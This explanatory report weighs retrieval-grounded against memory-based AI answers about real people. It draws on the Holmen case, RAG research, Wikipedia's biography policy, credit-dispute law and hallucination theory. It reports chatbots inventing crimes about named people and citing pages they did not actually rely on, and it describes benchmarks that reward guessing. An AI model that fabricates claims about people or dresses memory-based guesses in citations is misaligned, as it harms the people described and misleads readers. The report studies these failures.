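# Should AI answers about real people come from retrieved sources or from the model's memory?

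## How a language model answers a question about a person

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about a named person in two ways. It can generate the answer from its weights, the numbers set by training on a very large body of text. Researchers call the information a model can produce this way its parametric memory. Alternatively, the system can fetch documents when the user asks, usually from the web, and the model writes its answer from those. This is retrieval-grounded answering, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the answer normally includes links to the pages. For most topics, the choice between the two is a matter of accuracy and cost, but a living person also has a stake in what an answer says about them.

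In August 2024 (the date given in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*), a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. According to the answer, he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. A court had supposedly convicted him of murdering both boys and trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The murder story was false. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, reproduced the answer in the complaint it filed for Holmen in Norway, which Ireland's data protection regulator now handles. Some details in the answer were correct. Holmen's home town is Trondheim, he has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real one in his family.

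OpenAI launched a search function for ChatGPT on 31 October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT now searches the internet when a user asks who somebody is, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In its complaint, noyb wrote only that a repeat might now be "less likely". This caution is right because the evidence is a before-and-after comparison for a single name, and OpenAI had changed the model as well as adding search.

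Nobody has established where the murder story came from. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb conceded to the BBC that the earlier prompts could have influenced the answer. The full conversation is not public. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, but it tried after OpenAI had added search, so its failure is weak evidence about the version Holmen used.

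### Answering from memory

A language model's training begins with predicting the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each one, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to give likelier words a higher probability, and it repeats this over millions of sentences. To answer a question, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and then predicts the next.

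A language model learns facts about people as a by-product of learning to continue text. If thousands of pages mention basketball near the name Michael Jordan, the model tends to continue text containing that name with basketball. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a common hypothesis that certain layers of the network store such associations roughly like a table of keys and values, in which a name can bring up the associated attributes. They add that this kind of memory is weak on facts that change and on facts that few texts mention. Most facts about most people either change or appear in few texts.

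Training does not record which text a fact came from. A newspaper profile, a forum post and a novel all change the same weights. So when a user asks a model without a search function for its source, the model has to generate one the way it generates any other text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, observe that such models commonly produce broken links or invent a document's title and authors.

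OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" and says on its help page that they keep no copies of their training text. This is correct about the file format but slightly oversimplifies how the models behave. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which specially built prompts extracted long passages of training text from early models, and they note that the risk is higher for text repeated often in the training data. Even then, the extracted text comes without a reliable reference to the page it came from.

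The model also picks each word partly by chance from several plausible ones, so the same question can get different answers. noyb told the BBC that when Holmen entered his brother's name, ChatGPT produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a fairly concrete account of why a model offers a biography when it could reply that it has no information. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's own models, the researchers found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this circuit, so the model answers. For "Michael Batkin", a name the model has no facts about, the circuit stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known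 answer" features, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

The same misfire happens without tampering when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the weights hold no facts about the person. The model then makes up something plausible. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found similar signals with a different technique. Adjusting them made a model refuse questions about things it could recall or make up attributes for things it could not. In Holmen's case, a few details about a father of three in Trondheim may have switched off the refusal when the model had no other facts about him, but this is a guess because nobody has examined that version of ChatGPT in this way.

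A language model's memory holds very little about most people. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 people, software tools and other entities. The models could not use search and were invited to reply "unknown". An entity's score is the share of models that produced at least one specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the question. The famous AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton scored 1.00, while ordinary working researchers averaged 0.40. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, so only about one model in eight produced such a fact about them, and the rest declined or made something up. Invented people, included as a check, scored at most 0.02. All the real people in the test had some public achievement. A man like Holmen, who has no comparable achievement,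 would presumably score close to the invented people.

### Answering from retrieved pages

A model that uses retrieval takes several steps between the question and the answer. The documentation of Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes a worked example in which a user asks for the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth.

1. The model chooses whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including information about specific people "that might have changed", and answers directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge". OpenAI likewise tells developers that its models can search or not, depending on the prompt, though it also offers an interface in which the model always searches first.
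2. The model writes a query. For Shannon it is "claude shannon birth date". ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. It may work in saved details about the user, and it may send narrower queries after seeing the first results.
3. A search service ranks the pages. OpenAI mentions only "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information. A site has to admit the company's crawler before it is eligible to appear.
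4. The system places text from the results in the model's context window, the stretch of text from which the model predicts its next word. Basic search with Claude loads every result. In newer versions Claude first writes and runs code that filters them. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and look for a phrase in it.
5. The model composes the answer, one word after another, as it would from memory.
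6. The system attaches citations. In Claude's case each one carries the page's address and title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI's carry the address, the title and the position of the cited claim in the answer. The model has often consulted more pages than it cites, and developers can ask for the complete list.

The last step of the retrieval route provides provenance, a record of the document and passage behind a claim, which the memory route cannot offer. This helps the person whom the answer concerns, because anyone who finds the claim wrong knows which page to check. Zhang and colleagues count this traceability and the ease of updating a document as the main advantages of retrieval. They also warn that each stage can introduce its own errors, since a badly cut passage or a poorly ranked page goes into the answer with the rest.

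A language model uses the same weights whether it answers from memory or from retrieved sources. From memory, it generates each word using a probability of the form P(next word | question, words so far). With retrieval, the passages are added to the input, and the form becomes P(next word | passages, question, words so far). Memory therefore affects nearly every step. It influences whether the model treats a question about a person as "stable" enough to answer without a search, and it shapes the query and any filtering. During composition, the model can use memory to complete a sentence when the passages supply only half the facts, or to override a passage that conflicts with what training made likely. It can even take the whole answer from memory and still cite a retrieved page. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that, on questions drawn from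 Wikipedia, about one citation in seven belonged to an answer that the model had not taken from the cited page. When no search runs, the answer comes entirely from memory, which is why Li and Shi call memory the default.

### Link, support and reliance

A rule that claims about people need a source can ask for three things of increasing strength.

The weakest requirement is that an answer include a link. Any system that prints citations meets it, even if the cited page has no bearing on the claim. A link to a relevant page doesn't guarantee that the claim is true either. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German-language court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. If Copilot had linked to one of his court reports, a hurried reader might have taken it as confirmation, because the report would have contained both his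 name and the crime.

Under a stricter rule, the linked passage must support the claim, meaning that it states or entails the claim when read in context. Bernklau's reports don't meet this rule because they describe somebody else's conduct. Any reader can check for support by opening the page, as OpenAI advises its users to do. A correctly cited answer can still be false, because a model can faithfully repeat a page that is wrong.

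The strictest version also requires reliance, meaning that the model took the claim from the cited passage rather than adding the citation to something it already had in memory. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one to a document that the system retrieved, that supports the statement, and that had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital. It is given two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises the city's nightlife. Citing the nightlife page provides a link but no support. Citing the other page provides support, but the output looks the same whether the model took the answer from that page or already had it in memory and then found a page that matched.

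Whether a chatbot relied on the source it cites matters more to the person described than to a reader who only wants to know if the claim is true. That reader can just check whether the source supports the claim. If the claim came from a newspaper article and the newspaper corrects the article, the chatbot's next answer should change too. If the claim came from the model's weights, the correction may do nothing, and the chatbot may find another page to cite.

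In Anthropic's Shannon example, part of Claude's answer doesn't appear in the text it cites. The answer says Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The cited snippet, which breaks off at its length limit, includes the date but not the place. Petoskey may come from further down the Wikipedia page or from memory, and the citation record shown to the user doesn't show which. The uncertainty matters little here because the birthplace is a harmless fact about a man who died long ago.

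### Which person, and how public

How much this matters depends on who the person is. In its complaint, noyb describes Holmen as a "regular person" whom the public would not recognise, who holds no public office, whose job does not put him in the spotlight, and who has never been accused of a crime. This report uses that as a working description of a private individual. A public figure is someone whose office, work or fame gives strangers a legitimate interest in at least part of their life, though not necessarily all of it. Even a head of government has private medical records, and one event can make a private individual briefly newsworthy without giving strangers a legitimate interest in the rest of their life.

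Developers already treat public figures and private individuals differently. OpenAI accepts that its models learn to recognise public figures, but trains them to avoid requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. It leaves sites that collect personal data out of its training text. It also removes duplicates, partly to reduce the chance that a model learns about private individuals, since repetition fixes facts in the weights. As a result, a model's memory tends to be best for the people who have been written about most. But a model's familiarity with a person is a poor test of that person's public standing. The system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's published safety report on that model, is a famous document, yet Li and Shi found that on average only about 9 percent of models could state anything specific about its listed authors.

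Another difficulty is that thousands of people can share a name, so when a question gives only a name, the system first has to work out which person the user means. Li and Shi had to add a description to every name in their test, such as "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs", because otherwise they could not have marked an answer right or wrong. When a model answers from memory, it relies on associations shaped by text about every Wei Zhang, so a fact about one can appear in an answer about another (a namesake error). Search does not remove the problem, because a query for the name returns pages about several people and the model has to sort them. The query "claude shannon birth date" works because most of the results are about the same Claude Shannon.

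For the same reason, checking that a source supports an answer has to include checking that it is about the right person. If a user asks about the mathematician Wei Zhang, the answer may cite a page that explicitly states that a Wei Zhang lost a medical licence. The citation will look correct, even though the page is about someone else. noyb's archive search gives some reason to think that no namesake was the source of the Holmen story, but someone with a more common name could not rule this out so easily. Private individuals have the most to lose from a mix-up, because readers have no background knowledge that would make a wrong biography look strange.

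There are three views in the debate about what the rule should be. The first is that a system should make no claim about a named person without a source the reader can open. The position noyb took in 2024, that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", points in that direction. The second is that a model may answer from memory where its recall of the person is demonstrably good, but should search or abstain everywhere else. The third is that disclosure itself should be limited, because a fact about a private individual can be true and well sourced and still be something a chatbot should not tell just anyone who asks.

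## The case for requiring a retrievable source

Privacy lawyers, retrieval researchers and Wikipedia's editors have all argued for something close to the rule that a claim about a named person needs a source the reader can open. None proposed exactly that rule, but their arguments are fairly compatible even though their goals differ. The lawyers want chatbots to obey European data protection law, the researchers want better language models on every topic, and the editors were writing rules for an encyclopedia.

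noyb announced its first complaint against OpenAI in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). The organisation concedes there that mistakes may be tolerable when a student uses ChatGPT for homework, but calls them unacceptable in information about individuals. Maartje de Graaf, one of its lawyers, adds that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around".

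A student who copies a wrong date from ChatGPT chose to rely on it and suffers the consequences, but if a neighbour had asked ChatGPT about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the mistake would have harmed Holmen, who wouldn't have known that anybody had asked. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports a survey of 200 people, who preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from. A neighbour who looks somebody up out of curiosity has little at stake and may not care about the source, which is a good reason not to leave the matter to users' preferences.

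### From a source to a correction

A reader who doubts a cited claim can open the source instead of researching the claim from scratch. Worledge and colleagues use a test, proposed by Rashkin and colleagues in 2022, in which the reader puts "according to" and the source in front of the sentence and checks whether the result holds. Across the seven systems Worledge and colleagues evaluated, people took up to three times as long to verify citations when the answer heavily reworded and combined its sources. An answer that quotes the decisive sentence is therefore much more useful to a hurried reader than one that links to a long article. A direct quotation seems a fair minimum when an answer repeats an allegation of crime.

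A citation also gives the person described a source to contest. noyb filed its first complaint for an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune that he was that person. He asked OpenAI what data it held about him, and according to noyb the company disclosed neither the data nor its sources. He therefore couldn't tell whether a website had published a wrong date or the model had made one up. If ChatGPT had cited a page, he could have opened it and written to whoever ran it. He would still have had to come across the answer himself, because a citation doesn't alert the person it concerns.

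Someone also has to be able to fix the error. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company replied that it could not correct it. It could filter prompts that contained his name, but the filter would have hidden everything about him. That would be a poor solution for a public figure, and noyb objects that such a block leaves the false information in the system. When a date comes from a document, the operator can correct or remove the document without changing the model's weights. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason to replace models that rely on memory alone with retrieval-based models.

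A missing source is also a clear reason not to answer. A model working from memory has only its familiarity signal to stop it, and that signal sometimes misfires. With retrieval, an operator can bar the model from making a claim unless the search finds a page about it. If a search for Holmen's supposed conviction finds no such page, the model doesn't report one. But the search may miss a page that exists, and any pages it does return must be checked, often by a language model, to see whether they support the claim.

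Supporters need not assume that sources are right, only that people can find and fix a sourced error more easily than an unsourced one.

### Swapping the index

The idea that an operator can change answers by changing documents has had experimental support since 2020. In that year Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method that gave RAG its name. Their system was small by current standards. It combined a language model of about 400 million parameters (individual weights) with a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. For each question it fetched five or ten passages. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was roughly

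P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

where the sum runs over the fetched passages. A passage counts for more if the retriever rates it as a better match for the question. Both probabilities on the right depend on trained weights, but the passages themselves come from the index, and an operator can replace the index without any training.

Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and compared it with their main index, from December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who had been replaced between the two dates and asked the system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

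| Index in use | Correct for the leaders of 2016 | Correct for the leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights were the same in all four cases, so the change in the answers must have come from the index. The 12 percent may come from the model's memory or from 2018 articles that still mentioned the previous leader.

Lewis and colleagues tested the system under favorable conditions. They replaced every article at once, whereas a person who persuades one newspaper to correct an article leaves all the other copies online. World leaders are also among the easiest people to look up, and even with the right index the system got around three in ten answers wrong.

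The system still relied partly on memory. On a standard set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8 percent of those for which none of the fetched passages contained the answer. In another test, it wrote about Hemingway, and once it had produced the first word of a book's title, it seemed to complete the title without depending on any particular passage. The index swap is good evidence that documents can control what a system answers about people, but not that they always do.

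Later researchers have tried to keep specific facts out of the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to look up facts in a database mid-sentence. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the database stores the date and the town. The training procedure skips those words when it adjusts the weights, so the model isn't trained to recall them. Crespin (2026), in *KARLA*, describes a similar separation of facts from weights, which lets an operator update a fact with almost no effort and trace it to the knowledge base.

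In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tie each stored fact to the document it came from, which is almost exactly what a source requirement needs. They point out that with ordinary retrieval, the facts also remain in the model's weights.

Feldman and colleagues' own results suggest that the separation is incomplete. When they switched off the fact store, their 360-million-parameter model's score on questions about little-known subjects fell from 46.5 to 13.5 percent. They conclude that the knowledge had moved out of the weights. But an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text without a store, scored only 16.2 percent. The model without its store therefore did almost as well on these questions as one trained with no attempt to keep facts out, though some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. The gap was wider on a sentence-completion test, 27.4 against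 46.3 percent, so the method does keep some facts out. They leave larger models to future work, and the models behind commercial chatbots are far larger.

### Wikipedia's rule for living people

Publishers had rules about sourcing claims about people long before chatbots. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote on Wikipedia that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert Kennedy. The hoax stayed up until September. In May 2006 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote to its mailing list under the heading "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". He wanted editors to remove unsourced information "aggressively", especially negative information about living people. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons still cites his message.

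Under the May 2024 policy, editors must cite a reliable published source inline for every quotation and for anything somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. If contentious material about a living person has no source, or a poor one, they must remove it immediately, without waiting for discussion, even if it is flattering. Whoever adds or restores it bears the burden of evidence.

The policy is also strict about what counts as a source. Editors can't rely on a tabloid alone. They can't use blogs or social media posts unless the subject wrote them, and they can't support a claim with trial transcripts or other court records. When reliable sources disagree about a date of birth, editors must list all the dates rather than pick the one they consider most likely. A language model working from memory tends to give only the date that its training makes most likely.

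Any editor can enforce Wikipedia's policy by deleting the offending text, and the site's usual limit on repeatedly undoing other people's edits does not apply. Administrators can lock a page or block a persistent offender. If a biography has no source at all, an editor can propose it for deletion, and it may be deleted after seven days unless somebody finds one. The people described can also remove badly sourced material themselves, post on a noticeboard for such complaints, or write to a team of volunteers.

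Wales also told editors to remove a suspicious and possibly libellous statement and ask about it on the discussion page, rather than leave it in place with a "citation needed" tag. ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes is a weaker version of that tag, since it doesn't mark the doubtful sentence. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, makes a similar complaint about the notice, calling it a "tiny disclaimer".

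An editor who found the Holmen story in a Wikipedia article could have deleted it immediately. Editors can find such a story because everybody sees the same article, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and often nobody else reads it. Deleting the answer afterwards achieves little, so the chatbot would have to check the answer before the user sees it. Software would then have to make the judgements about reliable sources that Wikipedia leaves to people.

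Wikipedia and chatbots also cover different people. Wikipedia's editors generally avoid writing biographies of low-profile people whom reliable sources mention only for one event, while users can ask a chatbot about anyone. Most private individuals have no press coverage that would satisfy a Wikipedia editor, so a chatbot that followed Wikipedia's policy would decline nearly every question about them. Many supporters of a source requirement would consider that a success.

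Wikipedia's policy only partly supports the case for requiring a retrievable source. Its standard for including personal information is "higher than mere existence of a reliable source". Editors leave out home addresses and telephone numbers even when they can cite them, and they must seriously consider leaving out a criminal accusation against somebody who is not a public figure unless a court has convicted that person. A chatbot with perfect citations could still break these rules.

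### Credit reports and the right to dispute them

Wikipedia's rules mostly govern what its editors may publish, while American credit reporting law covers more fully what should happen after someone complains. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files on people's borrowing and sell reports to lenders, employers and others. In the first finding of the U.S. Code's *The Federal Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Congress wrote that inaccurate reports make the banking system less efficient and that unfair methods undermine public confidence in it. Agencies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what they must do when an error gets through.

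1. The consumer tells the agency that an item in the file is wrong or incomplete. The investigation is free.
2. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute to the furnisher, the bank or other company that supplied the item.
3. The agency has 30 days to investigate. It can take up to 15 more if the consumer sends further relevant information during that time.
4. The agency corrects or deletes the item if it turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or if the agency cannot verify it.
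5. The agency reports the result in writing within five business days. A consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement, which the agency may limit to 100 words, and later reports that contain the item have to show that the consumer disputes it.

The verification wording in the fourth step comes closest to a source requirement. The agency must delete any item it can't confirm, so the consumer doesn't have to prove that the item is false. The agency can restore the item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then tell the consumer within five business days. If the consumer asks, the agency must also notify people who received the report of the deletion, if they received it within the past two years for employment or six months for other purposes.

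Federal regulators collect complaints and forward them to the large national agencies, which have to review each one and report back. Consumers can also sue an agency that breaks the Act. But the dispute procedure depends heavily on the furnisher that supplied the item. According to a 2006 Federal Reserve report to Congress, the agency forwards the dispute, the furnisher investigates and replies, and the agency reviews the reply. A furnisher with bad records may confirm its own mistake.

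A chatbot operator could easily copy the deadlines, but a credit agency's records would be harder to copy. The agency keeps a file under each person's name and knows who supplied every item in it. A model's weights contain no such file, and OpenAI had no supplier to ask about Schrems's birthday. Retrieval solves part of this problem because a cited page has a publisher. However, the publisher never agreed to supply a chatbot with information, and the Act doesn't require it to answer the operator's questions. An operator that heard nothing within 30 days could still stop using the page to answer questions about that person, much as search engines in Europe have had to delist some pages since the *Google Spain* ruling of 2014.

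Notifying earlier recipients would be more awkward. A credit agency records who bought a report, but a chatbot operator would have to search its users' private conversations for the person's name, which raises another privacy problem. The ban on quietly reinserting a deleted claim is also harder to comply with, since a chatbot can pick up the same claim from another website or fall back on its memory. The fact store that Feldman and colleagues built, which has a source document for every entry, is much closer to a credit file than an ordinary model's weights are.

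### What supporters still have to show

The case for requiring a source depends on whether retrieval makes answers about people more accurate in real systems. Equal accuracy might be enough, since errors are easier to fix when they have a source. The requirement would do harm if search brought in facts about namesakes more often than models invented facts when answering from memory.

The citations must also be reliable, meaning that the cited page supports the claim and the model relied on it. Earlier audits cited by Worledge and colleagues found that commercial systems left many sentences without a proper citation.

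Finally, corrections have to change the answer, whether a publisher corrects a page or an operator removes it. This condition matters most to the case for requiring a source, because contesting a source is pointless if the answer stays the same. A convincing test would repeat the index swap with private individuals, correcting one page at a time.

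## The case for answering from memory when the model is sure

The second view is that a model may answer from memory when it is very likely to be right, and should otherwise search or decline to answer. Requiring a source for every claim about a named person seems excessive, since a chatbot would then have to run a search before saying that Albert Einstein was a physicist. Much of the research behind the second view comes from people, several of them at OpenAI, who study why language models make things up and were not writing about privacy.

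Language models rarely get much-repeated facts wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give Einstein's birthday as an example. The best models also store more facts than they can recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its test. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts directly, but only 11 to 12 percent when they could reason before answering. Because they still miss about one fact in nine, answering from memory when the model is sure depends on the model being able to tell which facts it will miss.

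Searching also has drawbacks. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard retrieval method uses about 130 times more input text per question than answering from memory. Search takes time, its results can change from day to day, and an irrelevant page or one that contradicts what the model recalls can make the answer worse. Search is also sometimes unavailable, because users can switch it off or run a small model on a laptop with no internet connection. If every answer about a real person had to come from a retrieved source, a model without search could not name the first president of the United States.

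Supporters of this view also think the underlying problem is that models guess, and that requiring sources doesn't fix this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with search will still guess when the search finds nothing useful, if its training has rewarded guessing.

### Why models guess

Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The researchers trace such answers to two stages of a model's development.

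In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Their argument is that a model would make things up after this stage even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare generating statements with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also generate badly:

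error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday, |E| is large because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the gap between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, so the sorting error is close to one half and nearly every date the model generates is wrong.

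To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many the text leaves out. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily the ones that appear once.

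This fits what Li and Shi found about memory for people. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents, while a private individual's may appear only in an obituary or not at all.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. In very simple models trained on facts about films, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent as the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent. The slope is about half what the butterfly argument suggests, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. They also found a positive relationship in language models fine-tuned on biographies. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40 percent. This remedy is awkward for facts about private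 individuals, because it undoes the protection that removing duplicates gives them.

The bound has limits. Its first version, which Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, didn't account for questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption, one form of that early bound gives no information when the training text is large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Facts that appear only once in the training text don't explain every error either. Models often invent book and article references, although most publications appear in several places online. The bound also applies to pretrained models, which chatbot developers then train further. It doesn't cover every system, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never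 makes anything up.

The second stage ought to teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to do so on the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know a birthday does better to guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of a point, than to decline. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer with errors in it.

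### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose the model should answer only when p is above some threshold t. At p = t, answering and declining should then be worth the same, which gives t = (1 − t) × L, so L = t/(1 − t). With this penalty the average score for answering simplifies to

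(p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Ordinary scoring is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer costs nothing and guessing always pays.

The threshold can depend on the claim. An operator might choose t = 0.75 for a person's occupation, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer 3 points, and t = 0.99 for a criminal conviction, which makes it 99. These thresholds are only illustrations. Kalai and colleagues suggest 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for general tests, though their 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.

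| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, occupation (t = 0.75) | Average score, conviction (t = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.20 | −29.00 |
| 80% | +0.20 | −19.00 |
| 95% | +0.80 | −4.00 |
| 99.5% | +0.98 | +0.50 |

If a model is 95 percent sure of both a person's occupation and their criminal conviction, it should therefore give the occupation and leave out the conviction. A blanket source requirement treats the two claims alike. But a confidence threshold still allows some errors. If a model were exactly 99 percent sure each time it reported a conviction, one report in a hundred would be false.

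Somebody also has to choose the confidence threshold, t. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect real-world harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their list omits the person being described. A user who asks about a neighbour might accept 90 percent confidence, but the neighbour would want a far higher threshold before the model said they had a murder conviction.

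The effect of guessing is easy to see in two OpenAI models that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on many subjects (unlike OpenAI's PersonQA, which is only about people). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated account in *Nature*, and also tried telling the models to make their best guess.

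| Comparison | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini in both comparisons, even though it gives roughly three to four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, the 2025 scores per hundred questions would be −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

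The fifth row is the best evidence in the table for the second view. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, the share of questions it answered rose from about 37 to 98.5 percent. Its right answers rose by only 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by 56. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, about nine in ten of the questions it had declined were ones it would have got wrong.

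But GPT-5-mini declined too few questions. Even in the ordinary 2026 test, it was wrong more often than right when it answered. With the penalty of 3 suggested here for occupations, a model that declined every question would have scored much higher.

### Giving memory a source of its own

Even when a model is right to answer from memory, the person it describes has no source page to dispute. Some researchers have tried to fix this by training models to name the document a fact came from.

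In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made up 100,000 short documents, each with its own identifier and facts about at least two invented people, such as where they studied or worked. They continued training a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and cite an identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half, which the model had read but had never practised citing.

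When the identifier appeared only at the beginning or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite the right document, apparently because it linked the identifier with the whole document and not with each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its first citation was the right document for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. It therefore gave both a correct answer and the correct source for about 42 percent of the questions. Repeating the identifier also made the training text about 80 percent longer.

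Their software let the model produce only identifiers that existed, which rules out invented references but not wrong ones. They had also put each fact in only one document, so the model could have learned where Kyle Goodwin studied from only that document. On the web, hundreds of pages may repeat the same fact about a person, so naming one of them doesn't show that the model learned it there.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on more realistic documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the identifier after each fact gave correct citations only about 2.5 percent of the time on two of their four tests, one on scientific papers and one on newly written documents. They then generated extra training examples that restated the facts in different ways and linked them in both directions, from document to fact and from fact to document. This raised the share of correct citations to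 between 24 and 33 percent across the four tests. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, answered the questions about scientific papers with 93 percent accuracy but got none of the citations right, so the ability to state a fact is evidently separate from the ability to identify its source.

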